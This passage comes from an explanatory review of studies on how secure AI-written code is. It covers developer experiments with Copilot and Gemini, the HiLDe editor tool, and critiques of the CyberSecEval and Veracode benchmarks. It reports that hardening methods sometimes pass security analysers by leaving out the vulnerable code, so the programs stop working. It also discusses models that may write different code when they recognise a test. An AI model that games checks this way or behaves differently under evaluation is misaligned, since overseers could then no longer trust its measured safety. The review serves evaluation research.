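Everyone completed the connection task, but Copilot cut the average time from 26 to 14 minutes. On the OAuth task, it raised the number of working solutions from 10 to 20 of 22. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, so the number of working but insecure OAuth programs also doubled.

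A score that requires every protection can hide partial improvements, so the individual mistakes are more informative. On the connection task, 19 participants without Copilot and 18 with it allowed outdated encryption, and no one in either condition checked that the server's name matched its certificate. On the OAuth task, everyone left out the same three protections, including a random value that ties each login to the session that started it. Copilot didn't introduce these omissions, because developers also made them without it.

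Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One of them told Copilot to act as a security expert and still received code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected that mistake when the participant asked it to double-check the security. Five other participants mentioned a secure connection, but they had copied the phrase from the task description.

Mousavi and colleagues then extended this test to the 38 chats they still had by adding a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. These fixes are evidence of ability, because the request named no weakness. Copilot could often write the safer connection code, but neither it nor the developer had raised the issue earlier.

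Given the same request, Copilot did not add or recommend any of the three missing OAuth protections. An oracle hint would help show whether it could implement them.

### From preventing flaws to catching them in review

Developers' silence about security may be part of a wider change in how they work. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that developers used to think about security while writing code and now tend to do so when reviewing the assistant's code.

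In an initial interview about security, many participants described specific vulnerabilities. But by the paper's main account, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt. (Another passage puts the number at 12 of 14.) Only two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

One developer was building a page where users update their profiles. The assistant's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The developer knew enough about security to notice the flaw at once. The other developer finished a task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it described an attack that the developer had not considered.

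Participants had mixed views on whether assistants made them less careful. One said that with AI tools, "security considerations take a backseat in my head". Others had developed their own safeguards, such as denying the agent permission to change files or reviewing every edit separately.

Bappy and colleagues did not observe the same developers before they used AI, and no group worked without it, so the interviews and sessions describe how some developers work with assistants but can't show that assistants caused the change. Performance did not clearly depend on whether people learned to program before or after AI tools became common, but 14 sessions are too few to rule out a difference.

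### Showing developers what else the model could write

If developers mostly catch flaws in review, a tool could make the review easier. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, built an editor extension that shows developers some of the choices a model makes as it writes. It uses the model's token probabilities:

1. The model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes a completion, and HiLDe records the most likely alternatives for each token.
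2. The same model continues each alternative to the end of the line.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, explains how each new line differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters.
4. The editor highlights a few places where the first model was uncertain and the second rated the difference as important.
5. If the developer picks an alternative, the first model rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

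In one example, the model hashes a password with SHA-256, which is fast and so lets an attacker try many guesses. One alternative is scrypt, which is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory. The developer sees both lines with a short explanation and can switch with a keystroke.

Eighteen people, mostly students, each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model and could show up to five complete alternatives, but it had no highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks on which the model tended to write vulnerable code. They did not tell participants to focus on security and asked only for code that participants would feel comfortable publishing.

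Participants' code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31% reduction (p = 0.01). The code passed the basic tests in 70 of 72 cases, so the reduction did not come from broken programs. Participants deliberately repaired about 30 flaws with HiLDe and 12 with the ordinary assistant. Every solution from the ordinary assistant hashed passwords insecurely. Its five alternatives were often nearly identical, and some participants took this as a sign that the code was correct.

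This result bears on ability because the same model wrote both the flawed lines and the safer ones. Changing one token in the line was enough, without retraining or a prompt about security. At least for password hashing, the model could write safer code than it first produced.

The evidence is limited because a safer alternative isn't always secure. The scrypt line in the paper's example uses a fixed salt, a value that should be random for each password, and the developer has to correct that separately. Participants often chose a path check that blocked one way out of the permitted folder, but none chose the function that would have blocked symbolic links, which are files that point to another location.

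The developer, not the model, chose the safer line, with help from the second model's explanations, which often named the security problem. HiLDe therefore shows that the model could generate some secure code, but not that it recognised the code as secure. Participants also spent 76 seconds on each suggestion with HiLDe, against 36 with the ordinary assistant, so part of the benefit may come from slowing them down. Giving users of the ordinary assistant the same explanations would help to separate these effects.

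### What the studies can attribute to the model

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the assistant, but only as those developers used it. It doesn't let them draw the same conclusion from differences within a group. Perry and colleagues found, for instance, that participants who changed the assistant's temperature setting, which controls how varied its answers are, wrote insecure code less often on most tasks. Changing the setting may have helped, or more skilled people may have been more likely to change it.

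The instructions also affect what a study measures:

| Study | What participants heard about security | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | The problems were "security-related" | Effect of having an assistant |
| Sandoval and colleagues | The study measured the assistant's effect on writing code | Effect of having an assistant |
| Jost and colleagues | Pay attention to security | Effect of having Gemini, weakened by exclusions |
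| Mousavi and colleagues | The researchers would assess security | Effect of having Copilot |
| Anaya González and colleagues | Submit code you would be comfortable publishing | Effect of HiLDe compared with an ordinary assistant |
| Bappy and colleagues | An interview about security came before the tasks | How developers describe and do their work, but no causal effect |

In the Copilot experiment, every participant knew that security mattered, but very few told Copilot, so it mostly worked in its default condition. The unaided developers, by contrast, worked with a security reminder, which Mousavi and colleagues gave them because earlier research had found that developers need a clear request before they write secure code.

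A study that reminds participants about security may underestimate how much an assistant helps in ordinary work, where unaided developers would write less secure code. It could also underestimate the harm if reminded developers check the assistant's code more carefully than usual. Running the same experiment with and without the reminder would show which effect is larger.

The code submitted in these experiments doesn't show on its own why the model wrote a flaw. To find out, researchers need to save the model's suggestions before anyone edits them, then send the same prompts again with a reminder or an oracle hint. The follow-up prompts in the Copilot experiment did part of this. Testing the model without a developer also helps. Sandoval and colleagues had code-cushman-001 write the whole shopping-list program and audited five of the results. These had 2.02 severe weaknesses per compiling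 function, compared with 2.09 for people alone and 2.21 for people with the assistant, so code from all three was about equally insecure on this task.

### Choosing a human baseline

A vulnerability rate of 60% is hard to judge without a human baseline, because developers might do no better on the same task. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, set out conditions for a fair comparison. People and models should receive the same instructions, and their code should run in the same environment and undergo the same tests. Researchers should also decide what level of human skill to compare with a given model, since a student and a senior engineer are very different baselines.

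Their trial run shows how easily the choice of people can distort the result. Five OpenAI models attempted 13 Python exercises 60 times each, and about two-thirds of the programs gave the correct answer. The human comparison used published reference solutions and code from high-ranking entrants in a programming contest, all of which worked. These people had already solved the problems and chosen to publish their answers, so their code is weak evidence about ordinary developers. The analyser also found too few security problems to compare people with models. Those it found tended to depend more on the exercise than on the model, and some also appeared in the human code.

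Egli and Balebako recommend checking security only in code that passes the functional tests. This avoids giving credit to broken programs, but it can introduce a bias. On the OAuth task in the Copilot experiment, 10 people finished without help and 20 finished with Copilot. The 10 were probably more skilled than average, so comparing only working programs compares a more select group with a broader one. Reporting the share of all people attempting the task who produced working, secure code avoids this problem.

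Comparing developers with a model also requires matching tasks. On the SQL injection scenarios by Pearce and colleagues, 58% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. Among the freelancers who worked without AI in the Gemini experiment, 21% of working solutions allowed SQL injection. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the freelancers built a different program and were told to consider security. A fair baseline for the login function would come from developers who received the same request as the model, with no mention of security. If 60 of 100 developers also joined user input into the query, the model would be no worse than common practice, but it might still be able to write the parameterised version whenever asked.

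## Whether published vulnerability rates measure propensity

Some benchmarks present a vulnerability rate as a measure of what a model tends to do. The construct validity of such a rate is the degree to which it measures that tendency. It may be limited because a flagged program may be secure, an unflagged program may not work, and a model that failed a task may have been unable to do better.

### CyberSecEval

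Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval was an early case. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, described it as measuring models' "propensity to generate insecure code". They built it around a static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The test had three steps:

1. They ran the detector on open-source code and collected the places it flagged.
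2. They turned each place into a prompt. In autocomplete tests, the model received the ten lines before the flagged code. In instruction tests, it received a request that another language model had written from the flagged code and its surroundings.
3. They ran the same detector on the model's answer, which passed if the detector found nothing.

Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families failed 30% of the tests on average. To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand. Of the answers the detector flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79% of all insecure answers (its recall). Multiplying the measured rate by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimated true rate of 30% × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%.

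Even a corrected rate would not show a propensity to write insecure code, because nobody tested whether the models could have avoided the flaws. The framing of the autocomplete prompts also affects the rate, because each prompt contains the code that led up to a human programmer's mistake, and models tend to copy patterns from surrounding code.

Bhatt and colleagues found that better coding models wrote insecure code more often. They speculated that models which learn more from their training data also learn more of the insecure practices in it. If so, writing insecure code would be a default tendency, but there are other explanations for the finding.

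Weaker models may have produced more broken code. The benchmark has no functional tests to catch this, and an unfinished answer may contain nothing for the detector to flag.

The way the paper measured coding ability also creates some of the negative correlation between ability and security. It used BLEU, a score for how closely one text matches another, to compare each answer with the original open-source code, which the detector had flagged. A model that reproduced that code exactly would get a perfect score for quality and fail the security test.

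Memorisation could add to this effect, because the models may have seen the original files in training and the stronger ones may have memorised more of them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the risk and list the source of each test so that developers can exclude it from their training data.

Functional tests would measure ability independently of resemblance to flawed code. Santos de Moura and colleagues used such tests and found that the newest flagship model in each family wrote more secure, working code than the oldest.

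Later versions left these problems in place. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) kept the insecure-coding tests unchanged and added a check for models that refuse harmless security questions. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) ran the same tests on Llama 3 and described the prompts as "likely to induce insecure code output". According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), each release adds new types of test without replacing the old ones. Other evaluations have adopted the tests, including Kabanov's 2026 study and *aiXamine* (2025), which scores the answers with Code Shield, a newer Meta analyser.

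### How detection errors can reverse a ranking

A detector as accurate as CyberSecEval's can still rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose models A and B each write 100 programs:

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 35 | 37 | 72 |
| Secure programs flagged | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Measured vulnerability rate | 36% | 39% | 37.5% |

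The detector's overall precision is 96% (72 of 75) and its recall is 79% (72 of 91). Model B writes fewer vulnerable programs but gets the worse score, because the detector catches 90% of its flaws and only 70% of model A's. Model A might, for example, build its queries in helper functions that the detector's rules don't match.

If the detector caught the same share of flaws in both models' code and wrongly flagged the same share of secure programs, the measured vulnerability rates would be inaccurate but the ranking would be right. A fair comparison therefore needs the detector's error rates for each model. Bhatt and colleagues report error rates by language and overall, but not by model.

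Results from real analysers differ by more than they do in this example. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analysers on Python programs from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had extra security training. CodeQL found no problem in 98.8% of the programs, Bandit in 74.8% and Bearer in 65.4%. The analysers sometimes even gave opposite results on whether a change had helped. PromSec, which rewrites prompts in response to an analyser's findings, made code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral safer according to Bandit but less safe according to Bearer.

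Dai and colleagues then checked a small sample by hand and compared their verdicts with those of the three analysers and two language models. (They describe 44 programs, but their counts add up to 42.)

| Detector | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

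None of the five tools separated vulnerable from secure programs well. Llama flagged everything, and CodeQL missed 19 of 21 flaws. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw CodeQL can miss, in a function that turned a login token from a web request into Python objects, which lets an attacker run code on the server. CodeQL stopped tracking the token inside an error-handling block and reported nothing, while Bandit flagged the function.

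Human labels are open to dispute as well. One task in the study by Dai and colleagues was to run a backup script that the user provides. They count a solution as vulnerable because it doesn't check the script for malicious commands, and they count CodeQL as wrong for not flagging it. But the task required running the user's script. Having two reviewers label each program independently would show how often such disagreements arise.

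### Secure code that does nothing

Methods for making models write safer code have often looked better than they are, because researchers measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs for four such methods: SVEN, PromSec, SafeCoder (which retrains the model) and CodeGuard+ (which steers the choice of tokens towards secure code). One set of tasks was BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks with functional tests. These are the results for GPT-3.5 with and without PromSec:

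| | Without | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer finds nothing | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Bandit finds nothing | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Working | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Secure and working | 32.2% | 24.5% |

The last row counts a program as secure only if none of the three analysers flagged it. PromSec improved both security scores by about nine points but reduced the number of programs that were both secure and working.

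To find out why, Dai and colleagues looked at tasks where DeepSeek-Coder had written working but insecure code. Their percentages imply about 146 such tasks. With SVEN, the model's answers to 69 of them no longer triggered an analyser but also no longer worked. Across all four methods there were 183 such cases, and in 143 of them the model had left out the vulnerable code. For one file-creation task, the CodeGuard+ answer contained only import statements and the first line of the function. A few other answers were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated.

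Tessa and colleagues cite a similar result for SVEN. Its secure rate was 71.9%, but only 29.1% of its programs were both secure and working. That gap alone doesn't show that SVEN made programs less likely to work, because the original model might also have failed many functional tests. The comparison by Dai and colleagues is stronger evidence because it includes the original models. Tessa and colleagues also call 29.1% an upper bound, arguing that more analysers would find more flaws. But more analysers would also raise more false alarms, so the true rate could be higher. Their position paper presents many of its claims as hypotheses.

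Functional tests can be too strict. For their second set of 1,201 tasks, Dai and colleagues had a language model write test inputs and took the expected results from reference solutions. GPT-4o passed every test on only 8.7% of these tasks. They attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, but the tests may also have required details that the prompts left out.

Partly for this reason, they also propose a score that gives partial credit. An insecure program gets zero, and a secure one gets (e^c − 1)/(e − 1), where c is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes half of its tests scores 0.38. On the second set, PromSec raised GPT-4o's average on this score from 0.107 to 0.123, while the secure-and-working rate fell from 4.0% to 3.5%. Partial credit makes sense for a developer who plans to finish the code, but it is less suitable for measuring propensity, because the missing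 part may be where the model would have introduced a flaw.

### Tasks chosen to invite flaws

Every CyberSecEval task comes from code that the detector flagged, so the original programmers failed all of them by definition. A model that passes 70% of these tasks isn't necessarily safer than a typical programmer, and its 30% failure rate isn't the share of its ordinary code that is insecure.

The selection also carries over the detector's mistakes. If the detector has no rule for a weakness, that weakness appears in neither the tasks nor the results. A model that writes secure code fails the test if a rule wrongly flagged that same code.

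To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a researcher would need the share wᵢ of each type of request in real work and the model's vulnerability rate vᵢ on that type. The overall rate is the sum of wᵢvᵢ. If 10% of a developer's requests could result in one of the tested flaws, and the model introduces it in 44% of those cases, then 4.4% of all requests lead to such a flaw. The 10% is invented, and the real share will differ between someone who builds login pages and someone who analyses spreadsheets. Difficult tasks are still useful for comparing models or prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show differences between them.

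### Comparing only working solutions

Comparing only working solutions can be as misleading for models as it is for developers, because the models may have solved different tasks. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 60, of which 18 insecure | 60, of which 15 insecure |
| Hard tasks solved | 0 | 40, of which 24 insecure |
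| Insecure share of working code | 30% | 39% |

The stronger model looks less safe only because it solves the hard tasks, where flaws are more common. On the 60 tasks that both models solved, 25% of the stronger model's solutions are insecure, compared with 30% of the weaker model's.

Restricting the comparison to a shared subset of tasks removes this distortion. But the subset contains only tasks the weaker model can do, so it gives no information about security on hard tasks. The secure-and-working rate on all tasks covers the hard ones too. In this example, it is 42% for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger one.

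The same problem affects comparisons of one model before and after a change. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the insecure share of working code fell from 37% to 23% with PromSec. But the number of working programs also fell by more than a third, and those that still worked may have come from tasks where a flaw was already less likely.

### Veracode's flat average

Veracode has tested new models on the same 80 tasks since 2025. Each task is a single function with part of its code replaced by a comment describing what the missing part should do. The set has five tasks for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, outdated encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In log injection, an attacker adds a fake entry to a program's log by entering text that contains a line break.

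Veracode's prompts contain no security guidance, because programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications. Veracode checks the answers with its own static analyser and doesn't test whether they work. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) says that researchers checked a small subset by hand and that code which was secure only because it was incomplete was extremely rare.

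In July 2026 the average pass rate for 11 recent models was 56%, almost the same as the 55% in the first report a year earlier. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode concludes that progress in general ability doesn't automatically make code more secure. The flat average could result from a stable tendency in models to write insecure code or from the design of the test.

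The overall pass rate depends most on the mix of tasks. In July, average pass rates were 87% for encryption and 83% for SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that passed every task in the first two groups and failed every task in the other two would score 50%, close to the scores of most of the 11 models. If 70% of the tasks were database queries and 10% came from each of the other groups, the overall rate would be 69%, compared with 27% if 70% were logging tasks.

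The low scores are also hard to interpret. Veracode acknowledges that a model that sees only one function can't tell whether a variable contains a user's input. To be sure of passing, the model would have to clean every value before logging it, even if another part of the program already does. Veracode attributes these failures to "an architectural limitation" that more training data won't solve. Its test can't establish that, because none of the prompts mention security or say where a value comes from. If models cleaned the value when the prompt said it came from a user, most of these failures would reflect missing information or a default, not inability.

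The Java results look more like a habit. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), many models do much worse in Java even on SQL injection, which they usually avoid in other languages. Veracode suspects that the models learned this from old Java code. An oracle hint would show whether they can write the secure Java version.

Using the same analyser every time makes the results comparable, but it also repeats the analyser's mistakes. If the analyser doesn't recognise a valid way of cleaning a log message, it will wrongly fail every generation of models that uses that method.

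The set of models changes, too. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the top score of 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) points out that this average covers 18 models, up from 11, so stronger newcomers may account for some of the increase. Vonk also notes that the 62% is inconsistent with the other figures. The four weaknesses average only 50% and the four languages 53%, and the only weakness with a clear change was cross-site scripting, which rose from 15% to 18%.

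The July report has the same mismatch. Each weakness has 20 tasks, so unequal group sizes can't explain it. Veracode also gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models, and no mix of those two groups can average the headline 56%. The breakdowns must therefore include models that the headline figure leaves out, most likely the 100 or so that Veracode has tested since it began. The headline figure matches the average of the 11 newest models.

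If the October breakdowns also pool old and new models, they understate recent progress. Eighteen new models would have to pass about a third of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise the pooled pass rate from 15% to 18%. Publishing the breakdown for the new models alone would show whether they did.

Progress among the top-scoring models is less clear. The October announcement describes 73% as a new high, up from 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on the same benchmark. One task is worth 1.25 points, so if each model attempted each task once, the two scores differ by at most one task. Retesting some of the same models in every round would help separate changes in the models from changes in which models were tested.

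Veracode sells security scanners, including the kind it uses to grade the models, so it benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs scanning. Vonk notes that the October post recommends a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner over a leading model without one. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with a different analyser, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

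### Models that recognise a test

A model might also write different code when a prompt looks like a test. Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Veracode checked for this, although a lone function with a gap and a comment doesn't look much like ordinary work.

A model that recognises a security test might take more care than usual, making its measured vulnerability rate too low, while one that takes the prompt for a toy exercise might take less care, making the rate too high. The replay experiment by Deng and colleagues makes the second case plausible, since describing an application as ready for production more than halved the number of flaws. But that wording also gave the agent a reason to build something sturdier, so the result isn't evidence about test recognition.

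In a direct experiment, researchers would ask a model to write the same function twice, once as a benchmark item and once inside a realistic project with the same relevant information. In a separate copy of each conversation, they could ask the model whether it thinks the request is a test. If the model wrote safer code in the benchmark setting, mainly on tasks it identified as tests, that would suggest that benchmark scores understate how often it writes insecure code in real use.

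### A minimum design for a propensity claim

To claim that a model tends to write insecure code when it could do otherwise, a study needs at least the following:

1. **Matched prompts.** The default prompt, the reminder and the oracle hint should differ only in what they say about security. Several neutral wordings of the default prompt would show the effect of framing.
2. **Tests of working code.** Each program should undergo both functional and security tests. In one task from *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), a program has to read valid data in JSON, a common text format, and reject a malicious file in a Python format that can run code. An empty function fails the first part, and a careless one fails the second.
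3. **Repeated runs.** A single answer can't distinguish a model that always writes the joined query from one that writes it half the time.
4. **Pairing by task.** Researchers should compare prompts or models on each task before averaging. In the example with easy and hard tasks, suppose that both models wrote insecure code on 12 of the 60 shared tasks, only the weaker one did on six, and only the stronger one did on three. The comparison then rests on nine tasks, and a six-to-three split or a more uneven one would arise by chance about half the time.
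5. **The best result anyone can elicit.** Without it, a failure could reflect inability.
6. **Prediction on new tasks.** If the score measures a tendency, it should forecast what the model does on tasks that played no part in the estimate.

For each task i, let dᵢ be the secure-and-working rate with the default prompt and eᵢ the rate with the best help. The average of eᵢ − dᵢ across tasks estimates the additional share of answers that could have been secure and working. Where eᵢ is close to zero, the task provides no evidence of propensity, because the model may be unable to solve it securely.

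Adding tasks usually improves this estimate more than adding runs. Suppose the true differences vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and using one run per prompt adds a variance of 0.3 to each task's measured difference. With T tasks and n runs per prompt, the standard error is √((0.09 + 0.3/n)/T). For 80 tasks, it is about 7 points with one run, 3.9 with ten and 3.4 with 100. With 320 tasks and ten runs, it is about 1.9.

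Prediction is the hardest requirement. A forecast, whether it uses a simple average or a model such as the two-sided curve by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, should do better than one based only on the model's general coding ability and the difficulty of the tasks. Veracode's results suggest that a single number for all weaknesses would fail this test. The overall pass rate of 56% is far too low as a forecast for SQL injection and far too high for log injection. Separate estimates for each weakness would probably do better, and researchers could test them on new projects and in other programming languages.

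Some existing experiments meet several of these requirements. Repeating the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues with a reminder and an oracle hint would meet most of the others, and its tasks already have tests.
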